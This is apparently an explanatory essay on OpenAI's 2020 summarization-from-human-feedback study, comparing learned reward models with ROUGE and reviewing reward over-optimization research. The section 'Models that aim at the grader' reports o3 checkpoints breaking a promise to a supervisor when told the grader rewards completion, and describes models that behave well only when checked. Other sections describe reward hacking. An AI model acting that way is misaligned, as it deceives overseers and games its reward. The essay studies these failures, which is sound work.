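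The table shows how often each score predicted which summary a labeler preferred, in percent, with standard errors. The first three columns are for Reddit posts and the last is for CNN/DailyMail articles. "Copying" is the length of the longest sequence of word pairs that the summary shares, in order, with the source, divided by the number of word pairs in the summary. "Log probability" is the log of the probability that the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised Reddit model assigns to the summary.

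| Score | 1.3B supervised | 6.7B supervised | 6.7B human feedback | News, 6.7B supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 57.7 ± 1.3 | 56.9 ± 0.6 | 49.9 ± 2.1 | 55.2 ± 1.4 |
| Length | 54.4 ± 1.3 | 56.9 ± 0.6 | 55.8 ± 2.2 | 62.4 ± 1.4 |
| Copying | 58.0 ± 1.2 | 56.4 ± 0.6 | 52.7 ± 2.1 | 49.6 ± 1.4 |
| Log probability | 61.9 ± 2.1 | 54.3 ± 1.2 | 47.3 ± 2.2 | 47.6 ± 1.4 |
| 1.3B reward model | 65.8 ± 2.0 | 67.5 ± 1.1 | 57.4 ± 2.0 | 64.8 ± 1.4 |
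| 6.7B reward model | 70.8 ± 1.8 | 69.7 ± 1.1 | 62.3 ± 2.1 | 66.5 ± 1.3 |
| Another labeler | 68.6 ± 1.7 | 70.8 ± 2.6 | 60.4 ± 5.9 | 66.9 ± 4.3 |

In every column, the larger reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as a second labeler did. It can do this because it was trained on many labelers' choices, so their individual quirks partly cancel out. On pairs of summaries from the smallest model, it agreed with the researchers 78.0% of the time (± 3.9), compared with 77.7% for labelers and 59.1% for ROUGE.

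In every comparison, ROUGE was 11 to 13 percentage points less accurate than the larger reward model at predicting human choices. For the supervised models' summaries of Reddit posts, it did no better than a measure of how much text the summary copied from the post, which needs no reference summary. For news summaries, it did worse than picking the longer summary.

Length may predict labelers' choices better on news than on Reddit because the news summaries vary more in length. The researchers had limited the length of the Reddit training summaries, while the news model's summaries averaged 300 characters with a standard deviation of 103. Length explains only part of the reward model's agreement with labelers on news. The reward model favors the longer summary in 64.7% of pairs, and labelers do in 62.4%. If their choices were related only through length, they would agree on 0.647 × 0.624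 + 0.353 × 0.376 of the pairs, or 54%, but they agreed on 66.5%. For ROUGE, which scores the longer summary higher in 59.0% of pairs, the same calculation gives 52% agreement, compared with the 55.2% observed. ROUGE therefore adds little information beyond length on these pairs, and the reward model adds considerably more.

That result is more impressive because the reward model had never trained on news comparisons. Böhm and colleagues' reward model had not transferred to summaries of groups of articles. The two tests are too different for a direct comparison, but 64,832 comparisons and a much larger language model evidently produced something that carries over from personal stories to journalism. (The paper's main text puts the smaller reward model at 62.4% on news. Its detailed table gives 64.8%, and 62.4% is the figure for length, so the main text probably repeats the wrong entry.)

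The experiments that replaced ROUGE with a reward model left open how much of the gain comes from human judgments and how much from reading the source text. The log-probability row helps answer this because the supervised model also reads the post, needs no reference, and was the starting point for the reward model. Its log probabilities agreed with labelers' choices 47 to 62% of the time, compared with 62 to 71% after training on human choices. The control is imperfect because every extra word lowers a summary's log probability. Log probability favors the longer summary in only 26 to 36% of pairs, and a per-word average might have done better. Still, reading the source with a large language model was clearly not enough by itself.

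Labelers often disagree on such pairs, so a majority vote would be a better standard than one person's choice, but few pairs had three or more judgments. On news, ROUGE agreed with the vote 75.0% of the time (± 6.7) and the larger reward model 80.0% (± 6.1). The round percentages suggest that there were 40 pairs, with ROUGE correct on 30 and the reward model on 32. On the human-feedback model's summaries, ROUGE agreed with the vote only 35.0% of the time (± 10.5), apparently on 7 of 20 pairs. The 95% confidence intervals for ROUGE run from about 59 to 87% on news and from about 15 to 59% on the human-feedback model's summaries. Neither result is a good reason to revise the estimates from single labelers, which rest on hundreds or thousands of pairs.

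### Why agreement falls as the summaries improve

ROUGE's agreement with human choices was 7.0 percentage points lower on summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter human-feedback model than on summaries from the supervised model of the same size. The larger reward model's agreement was 7.4 points lower. Agreement also fell for copying and log probability, but barely changed for length.

Some of this decline comes from the labelers, whose agreement with one another also fell by about 10 points. A supervised model sometimes misses the point of a post or invents something, and a pair with one such summary is easy to judge. Training on human feedback makes these failures rarer, so more pairs consist of two decent summaries that differ in emphasis.

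The equal-difficulty assumption from the discussion of rater noise gives a rough correction. If two labelers agree with probability *a*, and a metric agrees with single labelers with probability *A*, then the metric agrees with the majority's choice with probability

$$q=\frac12+\frac{A-\frac12}{\sqrt{2a-1}}$$

For the larger reward model, *q* is 81% on the supervised model's pairs and 77% on the human-feedback model's. For ROUGE, it is 61% and 50%. Rater noise could account for about half of the reward model's decline, but it cannot explain ROUGE's 50%, because a score of 50% stays the same at any level of noise. These estimates are uncertain because the 60% agreement between labelers has a standard error of almost 6 points.

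Predicting human choices was also harder for the reward model because its training data included no summaries from this policy, and because the policy had already been trained to write summaries that the reward model scores highly. Most of the policy's summaries would therefore have had high scores, with smaller differences between them to indicate which one people would choose.

ROUGE has a different problem, which is that the reference stops being a good target once a model writes better summaries than the reference. Moving closer to the reference usually improves a weaker model's summaries, but for a model that has passed the reference, a difference from it may well be an improvement. Labelers preferred the human-feedback model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length.

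One of the study's sample posts comes from an 18-year-old who can't tell whether a girl he has taken out several times sees him as a boyfriend. In his own TL;DR, he writes that "feelings were obviously mutual". A labeler gave the TL;DR 4 out of 7 for accuracy and 6 overall. The summaries by both human-feedback models, which include his doubts but not that claim, got 7 in every category. Repeating the mistake would have raised their ROUGE scores, which measure word overlap with his TL;DR.

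ROUGE was also unreliable for ranking whole models. On Reddit, with the temperature at 0, the human-feedback models scored slightly lower than the supervised ones, although labelers preferred the human-feedback models. At higher temperatures, the human-feedback models scored higher. For supervised models, lowering the temperature changed ROUGE scores more than using a larger model did. On news, ROUGE scores matched the labelers' preference for human-feedback models over supervised ones when both were trained on Reddit. *Prompted Opinion Summarization with GPT-3.5* (2022) describes a similar concern, that ROUGE and BERTScore become less accurate as outputs approach human fluency and coherence.

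### Summaries altered on purpose

To test which differences a reward model responds to, which agreement rates don't show, Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve existing summaries with small edits. Other labelers then compared the two versions without knowing which was edited. The table shows how often each judge preferred the edited version. All figures for altered summaries here come from the study's Appendix G.6; the main text gives slightly different ones.

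| Effect of the edit on length | Labelers | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 76.2% | 63.6% | 66.0% |
| Longer | 88.6% | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| All edits | 85.6% | 81.2% | 83.7% |

Overall, the larger reward model recognized improvements almost as reliably as people did. However, it was biased towards longer text, which is hard to see in the averages because only about a quarter of the edits shortened the summary. Labelers also liked those edits less, by 12 points, but the gap for the larger reward model was 23 points. It missed a third of the improvements that shortened the summary.

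Correcting a single word could noticeably raise or lower the reward model's score. Changing "a girl told me she loved me" to "liked me" raised the score by 0.82, which corresponds to a predicted 69% chance that a labeler would choose the corrected version. In another summary, a friend smashes the writer's phone after being shown a picture of a tarantula. The editor changed the loss of "a good friend" to "a good phone", and the score fell by 0.64, which corresponds to a predicted 35% chance that a labeler would choose the correction.

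The researchers also built pairs in which one summary should clearly be better. Each percentage is the share of these pairs in which a reward model gave that summary the higher score.

| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | Same summary with people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences in shuffled order | 68.1% | 75.5% |
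| Title of the post | Title of another post in the same forum | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| Title of the post | Same title written twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference | Reference plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| Reference | First two sentences of the post | 71.0% | 73.8% |
| Reference | First three sentences of the post | 63.0% | 56.4% |

The reward models differ most clearly from word counting on pairs where one summary reverses who did what. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, while the larger reward model got 97% of these pairs right. The reward models were less good at noticing shuffled sentences, which ROUGE also largely misses.

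The posts in that row come from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, so their summaries should not end with "What should I do?" The smaller reward model still scored the version with the question higher about two thirds of the time, while the larger model did so a quarter of the time. About two thirds of the posts in the dataset concern relationships, and many of them ask for advice, so good summaries in training would often have ended with a question.

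The larger reward model was much worse than the smaller one at rejecting a summary that was just the title written twice. It also scored the reference above the post's first two sentences 74% of the time, but above the first three only 56% of the time. The third sentence may have added useful information, but a preference for length would also explain the drop. A policy trained on this reward could exploit such a preference, and people rating ordinary summaries might not notice it because they tend to like longer ones too.

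### The metrics the study left out

ROUGE was a weak baseline by 2020. Gehrmann objects that Stiennon and colleagues compared their data with ROUGE but did not use "widely accepted alignment metrics", existing collections of human preferences, or metrics that compare meaning. Two metrics of that last kind, BERTScore and BLEURT, were already available. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey that appeared in June, three months before OpenAI's paper, describes how each works. Gehrmann adds that OpenAI's next paper in this line, on the InstructGPT model, did not evaluate its reward model at all.

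Because of this omission, the study doesn't show how much of the gap between ROUGE and the reward model a better reference-based metric would have closed, or how well the reward model predicts the choices of people outside the project. The news test used different texts, but OpenAI had still trained the labelers to its own standard. OpenAI could have tested the reward model on outsiders' choices with little extra work by running it on ratings that other researchers had collected.

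Two later papers tested other metrics on human comparisons OpenAI released with the study. *Active Evaluation* (Mohankumar and Khapra, 2022) looked for ways to identify the best text generator with few human judgments, and used 4,809 comparisons between 11 of OpenAI's summarizers. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) tested whether ChatGPT could replace human judges. The table shows how often each metric picked the summary the labeler chose.

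| Metric | Mohankumar and Khapra | *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | | 58.7% |
| ROUGE-2 | | 50.0% |
| ROUGE-L | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| BERTScore | 44.5% | 56.7% |
| MoverScore | 40.7% | 58.6% |
| BLEURT | 42.5% | |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | | 61.8% |

(The second paper labels the 56.7% row "BARTScore", but the row stands where its other tables have BERTScore, so this is probably a misprint.)

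Every result in the first column is below the 50% expected from guessing. One possible reason is that the paired summaries came from different systems. As with GPT-3's news summaries, reference-based metrics may have given higher scores to models trained to imitate the references, while labelers preferred models trained on human feedback. The scoring method could also have lowered the figures. Mohankumar and Khapra counted a metric as predicting a tie when its two scores were close enough, and since the labelers' choices in this dataset include no ties, every predicted tie was an error. They normally tuned the cutoffs on separate human judgments but found no suitable set for summaries. The absolute numbers are therefore hard to interpret, but the comparison between metrics is more informative. In the same paper, BLEURT scored 7.5 points higher than ROUGE-L on translations. It did slightly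 worse than ROUGE-L on these summaries, which fits its training on translation ratings.

In the second column, the choice of ROUGE version matters more than whether a metric compares words or meanings. ROUGE-1 is almost 9 points above ROUGE-2, perhaps because often neither of two short summaries shares a word pair with the reference, so ROUGE-2 scores both zero. Stiennon and colleagues label their results only "ROUGE", so its poor performance might partly depend on the version they chose. ChatGPT did only 3 points better than ROUGE-1, but this was an early 2023 model, and its prompt asked which summary was better without explaining the labelers' criteria. A current model with the full instructions would probably do better.

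Neither paper tested OpenAI's reward model or reports restricting its pairs to summaries from one model, so the direct comparison Gehrmann wanted is still missing. But BERTScore came within about one point of ROUGE-L in both papers, as did BLEURT in the one paper that tested it. Either metric would have had to beat ROUGE by 11 to 13 points to match the reward model's lead in OpenAI's own test.

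## What happens as each score is optimized harder

A score that usually picks the better of two ordinary summaries can still fail when a program searches for the summary with the highest score. Stiennon and colleagues tested this in two ways. They trained policies on their reward model by reinforcement learning, and they also sampled many summaries and kept the one that scored highest on either the reward model or ROUGE. Only the second test compares the two scores directly.

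### Policies trained on the learned reward

In the first test, labelers compared each policy's summary with the TL;DR that the poster had written. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter human-feedback policy's summary 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size and about 70% for the 6.7-billion-parameter human-feedback policy. Both human-feedback policies scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the supervised models, so a team choosing by ROUGE would have picked the models that labelers liked less.

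Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. The larger policy got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the TL;DRs. It improved most on coverage. Longer summaries can cover more, and the policies had learned to write close to the 48-token limit because labelers tended to prefer longer summaries.

To separate quality from length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices. In effect, it gives each policy *i* a strength *a* and adds a term for the lengths *L* of the two summaries:

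$$\log\frac{P(i\text{ preferred to }j)}{P(j\text{ preferred to }i)}=a_i-a_j+c\,\log\frac{L_i}{L_j}$$

When the summaries are the same length, the last term disappears and the policies' win rates against the TL;DRs fall by about 5 points, leaving the larger policy at about 65%. Length explains about a third of that policy's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

The regression assumes that extra length helps every policy equally, which may not be true. When labelers rated summaries of news articles, an extra 100 characters was associated with 1.28 more points for the smaller human-feedback policy, but only 0.14 for the human-written highlights. The researchers also compared Reddit summaries of similar length, a simpler check that doesn't need this assumption, and the larger human-feedback policy beat the supervised model at every length.

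The news ratings also show that ROUGE can greatly exaggerate a difference in quality. The larger human-feedback policy, which had never trained on news, averaged 5.25 out of 7 with summaries of 175 characters. A supervised model of the same size, trained on the CNN/DailyMail highlights, averaged 5.40 with 300 characters. Labelers rated the two similarly, but the supervised model scored much higher on ROUGE.

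### Choosing the best of up to 2,048 summaries

For the direct comparison, the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model generated up to 2,048 summaries of each post, and a program kept the one with the highest score. The score was either ROUGE or one of three reward models: the two final ones and an earlier small one, trained on about 75% as many comparisons.

Best-of-N is inefficient but makes for a clean test. It uses only the order of the scores, so their scale doesn't matter. The number of samples also determines how far the selected summaries move from the model's usual output, whichever score does the selecting. Let *U* be the share of the model's summaries that score below the winner. The density of *U* is *Nu*<sup>*N*−1</sup>, which is also the factor by which selection raises the probability of a summary at that rank. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor:

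$$\text{KL}=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(N\,U^{N-1}\right)\right]=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

For *N* = 64, this is 4.16 − 0.98 = 3.17 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For *N* = 2,048, it is 7.62 − 1.00 = 6.63 nats. Taking 32 times as many samples therefore only about doubles the distance. The formula assumes that no two summaries tie. Ties, which are probably more common with ROUGE, make the true distance shorter.

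When ROUGE was used to select the best of *N* summaries, quality peaked at a smaller *N* and a substantially lower level than with any of the reward models, and then fell much faster. By the simple arithmetic of selection, a weaker score should produce a smaller gain but never a decline. Since quality did decline, higher scores must have gone with lower quality among the summaries with the highest ROUGE scores.

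ROUGE also had an advantage in this test because it compared each summary with the poster's own TL;DR, while the reward models were given only the post for reference. But a summary with a perfect ROUGE score would essentially repeat the TL;DR, so labelers comparing the two would prefer it about 50% of the time, a win rate that both human-feedback policies exceeded.

The researchers never trained a policy on ROUGE. They concluded that optimizing the reward model produces better summaries than optimizing ROUGE after using each score for best-of-N selection among samples from one small model, nearly all of them presumably in ordinary English. A policy trained on ROUGE by reinforcement learning can move much further from ordinary English, as it did in 2017 when it produced broken fragments, and would probably have done worse. For the reward models, the researchers did compare the two methods,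 and labelers found the summaries from best-of-N and reinforcement learning about equally good at the same average reward.

### Where the learned reward breaks down

The reward model also failed when the researchers optimized it hard enough. They trained a series of policies on an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter version and varied β, the strength of the KL penalty. With β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, the policies ended up 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from the supervised model, and weaker penalties let them move much further. As this distance grew, labelers' preference for the summaries first rose and then fell, while the reward model predicted continued improvement. For the policies furthest from the supervised model, the reward was anti-correlated with human preference.

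The study shows eight samples from a policy with a KL divergence of about 250 nats from the supervised model. If its summaries were about 50 tokens long, a typical token was about 150 times as probable under this policy as under the supervised model. All eight samples follow one template, in which somebody stubbornly or obsessively does something and the text includes three question marks, "negatively effecting" and "dumbass". Most end in a plea such as "pls halp". The summary of a post about a broken fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???"

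The summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts. The template may come from the training data, where many posts describe a conflict and ask for advice. "pls halp" may score well because of the same weakness that made the final small reward model give higher scores to summaries with a needless "What should I do?" at the end. The researchers did not test this explanation.

This failure would have shown up in the ROUGE scores. In one of the eight posts, a 28-year-old man says he wants to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary shares only "gymnastics" and "and" with his TL;DR, which gives a ROUGE-1 score of 0.08. ROUGE and the learned reward are wrong in different ways, so a sharp drop in ROUGE during training on the reward could be a useful warning. A small drop means little, since ROUGE also fell slightly for the successful policies.

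### The shape of the rise and fall

Mapping this curve precisely with human labelers would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model called the gold model. (This is Leo Gao, not the Gao of SUPERT.) The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the policies' answers with the gold model.

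With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score *R*, measured from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α sets the initial gain and β, which is unrelated to the KL penalty, sets how quickly the gain wears off. Both depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-N, the peak is at *d* = α/2β, and the gain is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at *e* times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to *N* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *N* = 60,000.

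Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their scores withstood more optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance, whatever their size. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

The KL penalty acted like early stopping. It affected how far a policy moved, but the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without it. If that also holds for summaries, the penalty in the 2020 study helped by keeping the final policies within 14 to 18 nats of the supervised models, not by improving their summaries at that distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

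They mainly attribute the fall in the gold score to a change in the kind of text being scored. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may learn that length is good and continue to reward it in answers far longer than any it was trained on. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would not be enough to explain the fall, because the gold score would then rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall.

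Optimizing an imperfect reward does not always make outputs worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every output. That reward still ranks the outputs perfectly, so selecting by it does no harm. The same paper cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which more optimization can also make outputs worse from the start, or worse at first and then better.

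### More data and other kinds of reward

More human comparisons allow more optimization, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-N up to 8,192. They also proved, for a simplified model of the problem, that the best attainable gain grows roughly as

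$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the policy may use. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, moving further from the starting policy brings no more gain and risks over-optimization. If the gain were exactly proportional to this expression, doubling OpenAI's 64,832 comparisons would raise the ceiling by only about 3%.

In the experiments, the highest gold score closely followed the square root of log *M*, with an *R*² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. Log *M* itself fit almost as well, at 0.990, and fit slightly better than the square root when the smallest proxy was trained on noisy labels. The evidence for slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The overall pattern held even when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

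For OpenAI's summaries, log *M* is about 11. The final policies, at 14 and 18 nats, were somewhat past that limit but still good, while the policy at 250 nats was far past it. This comparison is rough because the formula describes the most efficient use of KL divergence, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-N for the same improvement.

The same rise and fall occurs with other rewards. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria for a good answer. In its medical experiment, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then fell, while the score used in training rose to 72%. The policy was worse at step 600 than at step 240. In the science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

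Some newer methods train the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they can over-optimize too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

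### Models that aim at the grader

The policy that wrote "pls halp" probably was not aware of being scored. Training had made certain phrases more frequent. Later language models can reason about how they will be graded, which creates a different risk. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They distinguish this from reward hacking in a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). For example, a model that has learned to skip difficult software tests is hacking its reward, but it may do so from habit, without considering the grader.

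A team from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, and the other copy's documents described the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish.

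A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they said that it rewards honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 as training went on. The gap also grew on average for questions of coding style, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little.

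None of these tests involved summaries. But a summarizer that aimed to satisfy its grader rather than to summarize well would be hard to detect with the usual evaluation, in which the people who supplied the training judgments also judge the results. It would do well whenever they were checking but might behave differently otherwise. Using ROUGE would not prevent this, since a capable model could aim for word overlap just as well as for a labeler's approval.

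### Why the learned reward did better

The best-of-N test used both scores to select from samples of the same supervised model, at nearly the same KL divergence for each *N*, so ROUGE's worse results must come from how it ranks summaries of a single post. This is consistent with the agreement rates on pairs from this model, where the larger reward model did much better than ROUGE.

Length probably doesn't explain the difference. On random pairs from the same model, ROUGE scored the longer summary higher 58.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the larger reward model and 52.6% for the smaller one, so selecting by ROUGE should have favoured longer summaries more than selecting by either reward model. But the pattern could differ among the top few of 2,048 samples, and the study reports no length correction for this test. Length matters more for the policies trained by reinforcement learning,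 which could learn to write longer summaries.

The effect of not relying on a reference summary is harder to separate from the effect of using human judgments. ROUGE rewards similarity to the poster's TL;DR, while a reward model can give a higher score to a better summary. Selecting summaries by BERTScore or BLEURT, which also depend on the TL;DR, would have been a useful control. Gehrmann says that rewards comparing meaning had already led to much less gaming than rewards based on word overlap. ROUGE was therefore a weak baseline here, as it was in the study's comparison of agreement rates.

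Fresh labels on the policies' own outputs matter more for how far reinforcement learning can go than for selection. They were not needed to beat ROUGE at selection because the samples came from a supervised model. Before training the final reward models, the researchers added about 17,600 comparisons, of which about 12,100 included a summary from a policy trained on the earlier version. Labelers could then penalize new flaws before the next round. In the 2019 experiments, such updates had led to summaries that people liked better.

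The formula for reinforcement learning gives an idea of the possible benefit. If a team covers the distance *d* in *k* equal stages and trains a new reward model before each, the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac dk\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k$$

At the distance where the gain from a single round peaks, that gain is β*d*. Four rounds would add 1.39β*d* at the same distance, more than doubling it. This estimate is optimistic because Gao and colleagues had to assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Still, new human judgments can correct a learned reward where a policy has begun to exploit it. ROUGE has no learned parameters to retrain, so a team could only pay for more or better references.

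### The missing comparison with written summaries

The human-feedback policies may also have outperformed the supervised models because only they benefited from the labelers' thousands of hours of work. The supervised models learned from TL;DRs that Reddit users had written for their own purposes, often badly. If the labelers had spent the same hours writing good summaries, a supervised model trained on them might have closed some of the gap. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say that such a baseline would have been too expensive.

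A year later, an OpenAI team of mostly the same researchers partly filled this gap. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained models to summarize whole novels. A program splits the book into passages, and the model summarizes each passage, then groups of those summaries, until one summary remains. The same labelers wrote example summaries and compared the models' outputs, so both kinds of data came from equally careful people. Labelers also judged how good each summary was for its length, which should have reduced the incentive to write longer ones.

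For passages near the start of a book, training a 6-billion-parameter model on 5,000 written summaries and then 5,000 comparisons gave about the same quality as training it on 10,000 written summaries. With twice as much data, 10,000 of each was clearly better than 20,000 written summaries. It also took less of the labelers' time, about as much as writing 13,300 summaries, because each comparison took a third as long as writing a summary.

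This result suggests that the advantage of human feedback in 2020 did not come only from better data. But every policy started from a model trained on written summaries, so the comparisons supplemented those summaries, and their benefit was clear only after about the first 10,000 comparisons. The result also comes from one model size and one kind of text.

The reason comparisons help so much is not obvious. A reward model can't contain more information than the comparisons it learned from, so in principle a policy could learn just as much from them directly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) tests several explanations and finds most support for one that applies where judging an answer is easier than producing it. In that case, a simple judge is easy to learn, and reinforcement learning only has to search among the policies that score well under that judge.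 Summarization seems to fit, since most readers find it easier to tell that a summary misses the point than to write a good one.

### ROUGE and human ratings on whole books

Wu and colleagues tested the complete system on 40 popular books published in 2020, later than the model's original training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote a summary and rated the models' summaries. The 175-billion-parameter policy trained on human feedback did significantly better than a supervised model of the same size, but much worse than the human writers. Labelers gave just over 5% of the policy's summaries a 6 out of 7 and over 15% a 5.

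The team measured ROUGE on BookSum, a separate collection of books with reference summaries. The first row of the table shows the score of sentences that a program copied from the book after searching for the best match with the reference, so it does not represent a real summarizer.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied sentences, chosen using the reference | 46.6 | 9.2 | 18.3 | 0.082 |
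| T5, trained on the BookSum references | 39.5 | 7.7 | 13.8 | 0.060 |
| Human feedback, 6 billion parameters | 36.8 | 7.2 | 14.8 | 0.125 |
| Human feedback, 175 billion parameters | 41.5 | 10.5 | 16.9 | 0.182 |
| The same, trained only on the opening part of each book | 43.2 | 10.6 | 17.1 | 0.178 |

Training on human feedback had slightly lowered ROUGE on Reddit. On BookSum, the large human-feedback policies scored higher on ROUGE than T5, even though T5 had trained on BookSum's references and nobody had optimized the policies for ROUGE. So raising human approval doesn't necessarily lower ROUGE. However, the comparison with T5 is uneven because the models differ in size. T5 has 11 billion parameters, and the human-feedback policy with 6 billion scored below it on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2.

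The copied sentences had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores in the table, but less than half the BERTScore of the large policies. Single sentences from a novel usually describe one moment in detail, so they summarize the plot poorly even when their words match the reference well. No one rated these extracts, though doing so would have been a good test of what optimizing ROUGE does to a book summary.

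The ROUGE results also can't be compared directly with the human ratings. BookSum contains different books, and the team reports no ROUGE scores for the supervised model or for human writers. Labelers rated the final summary of each book, but the team calculated ROUGE on the summaries from one level below, joined together, because the final summaries were much shorter than BookSum's references.

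## Overlap scores as rewards when the references are strong

ROUGE did badly in the 2020 best-of-N test, where the references were TL;DRs that were often worse than the summaries being scored. Five years later, a research team could buy a much better reference from a strong language model for about half a cent. Chang and colleagues used strong references to test BLEU as a reward for training chatbots, and it did nearly as well as a large reward model. Their study is the strongest evidence against dismissing overlap rewards altogether.

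### Agreement with chatbot users

The first experiment used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, read answers from two models and pick the better one. Chang and colleagues took 889 of these choices, leaving out ties, and had other language models write reference answers to the same requests. They then counted how often each score favoured the answer the user had picked.

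| Score | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model | 60.9% |
| Length (always pick the longer answer) | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references by strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

(The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the last figure.) Each percentage has a margin of error of about 3 points, so BLEU's shortfall against the reward models could be due to chance. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the only reference, ROUGE-L and BERTScore agreed with users about as often as BLEU did. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score worked better than either alone, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

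In one example, a user asked for the world population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English. The answer with the higher BLEU score matched the reference's language headings and the figure 6.1. Many chatbot requests have a right answer or a required format, which a good reference contains. BLEU did worst relative to the reward models on mathematics and reasoning, where two correct solutions can look quite different.

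These pairs were easier to judge than the ones in OpenAI's 2020 study, because the two answers came from different models, and some Arena models were much better than others. A rule based on length alone matched users' preferences 65% of the time, compared with 54 to 57% for the supervised models' Reddit summaries. But BLEU beat the length rule by 9 points here, while ROUGE beat it by at most 3 on those summaries. Chang and colleagues did not test BLEU on pairs of answers from the same model, which is the comparison that matters in training. The result is also weak evidence about summaries, since only 390 requests in a larger sample of about 18,200 from Arena asked for one.

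### Training on BLEU with GRPO

For training, the researchers drew 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from a public collection called Tulu 3. Each prompt came with a reference answer. People had written about 45% of these answers, and language models had written the rest. The researchers had the untrained model answer every prompt, scored its answers with BLEU, and kept the 5,000 prompts with the lowest scores.

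They then trained the model on these prompts with GRPO, which rescales each answer's reward relative to the other answers to the same prompt. With *G* answers per prompt (eight in this study) and rewards *r*₁ to *r*<sub>G</sub>, the rescaled reward, or "advantage", is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four answers have BLEU scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.20, their advantages are −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. Training makes the tokens of the last answer more likely and those of the first two less likely. To keep each step small, GRPO maximizes

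$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

for every token, where ρ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. Once ρ has moved by more than ε in the direction that training favours, a further change brings no benefit. PPO uses the same clipping, but it normally trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, and many versions add a KL penalty.

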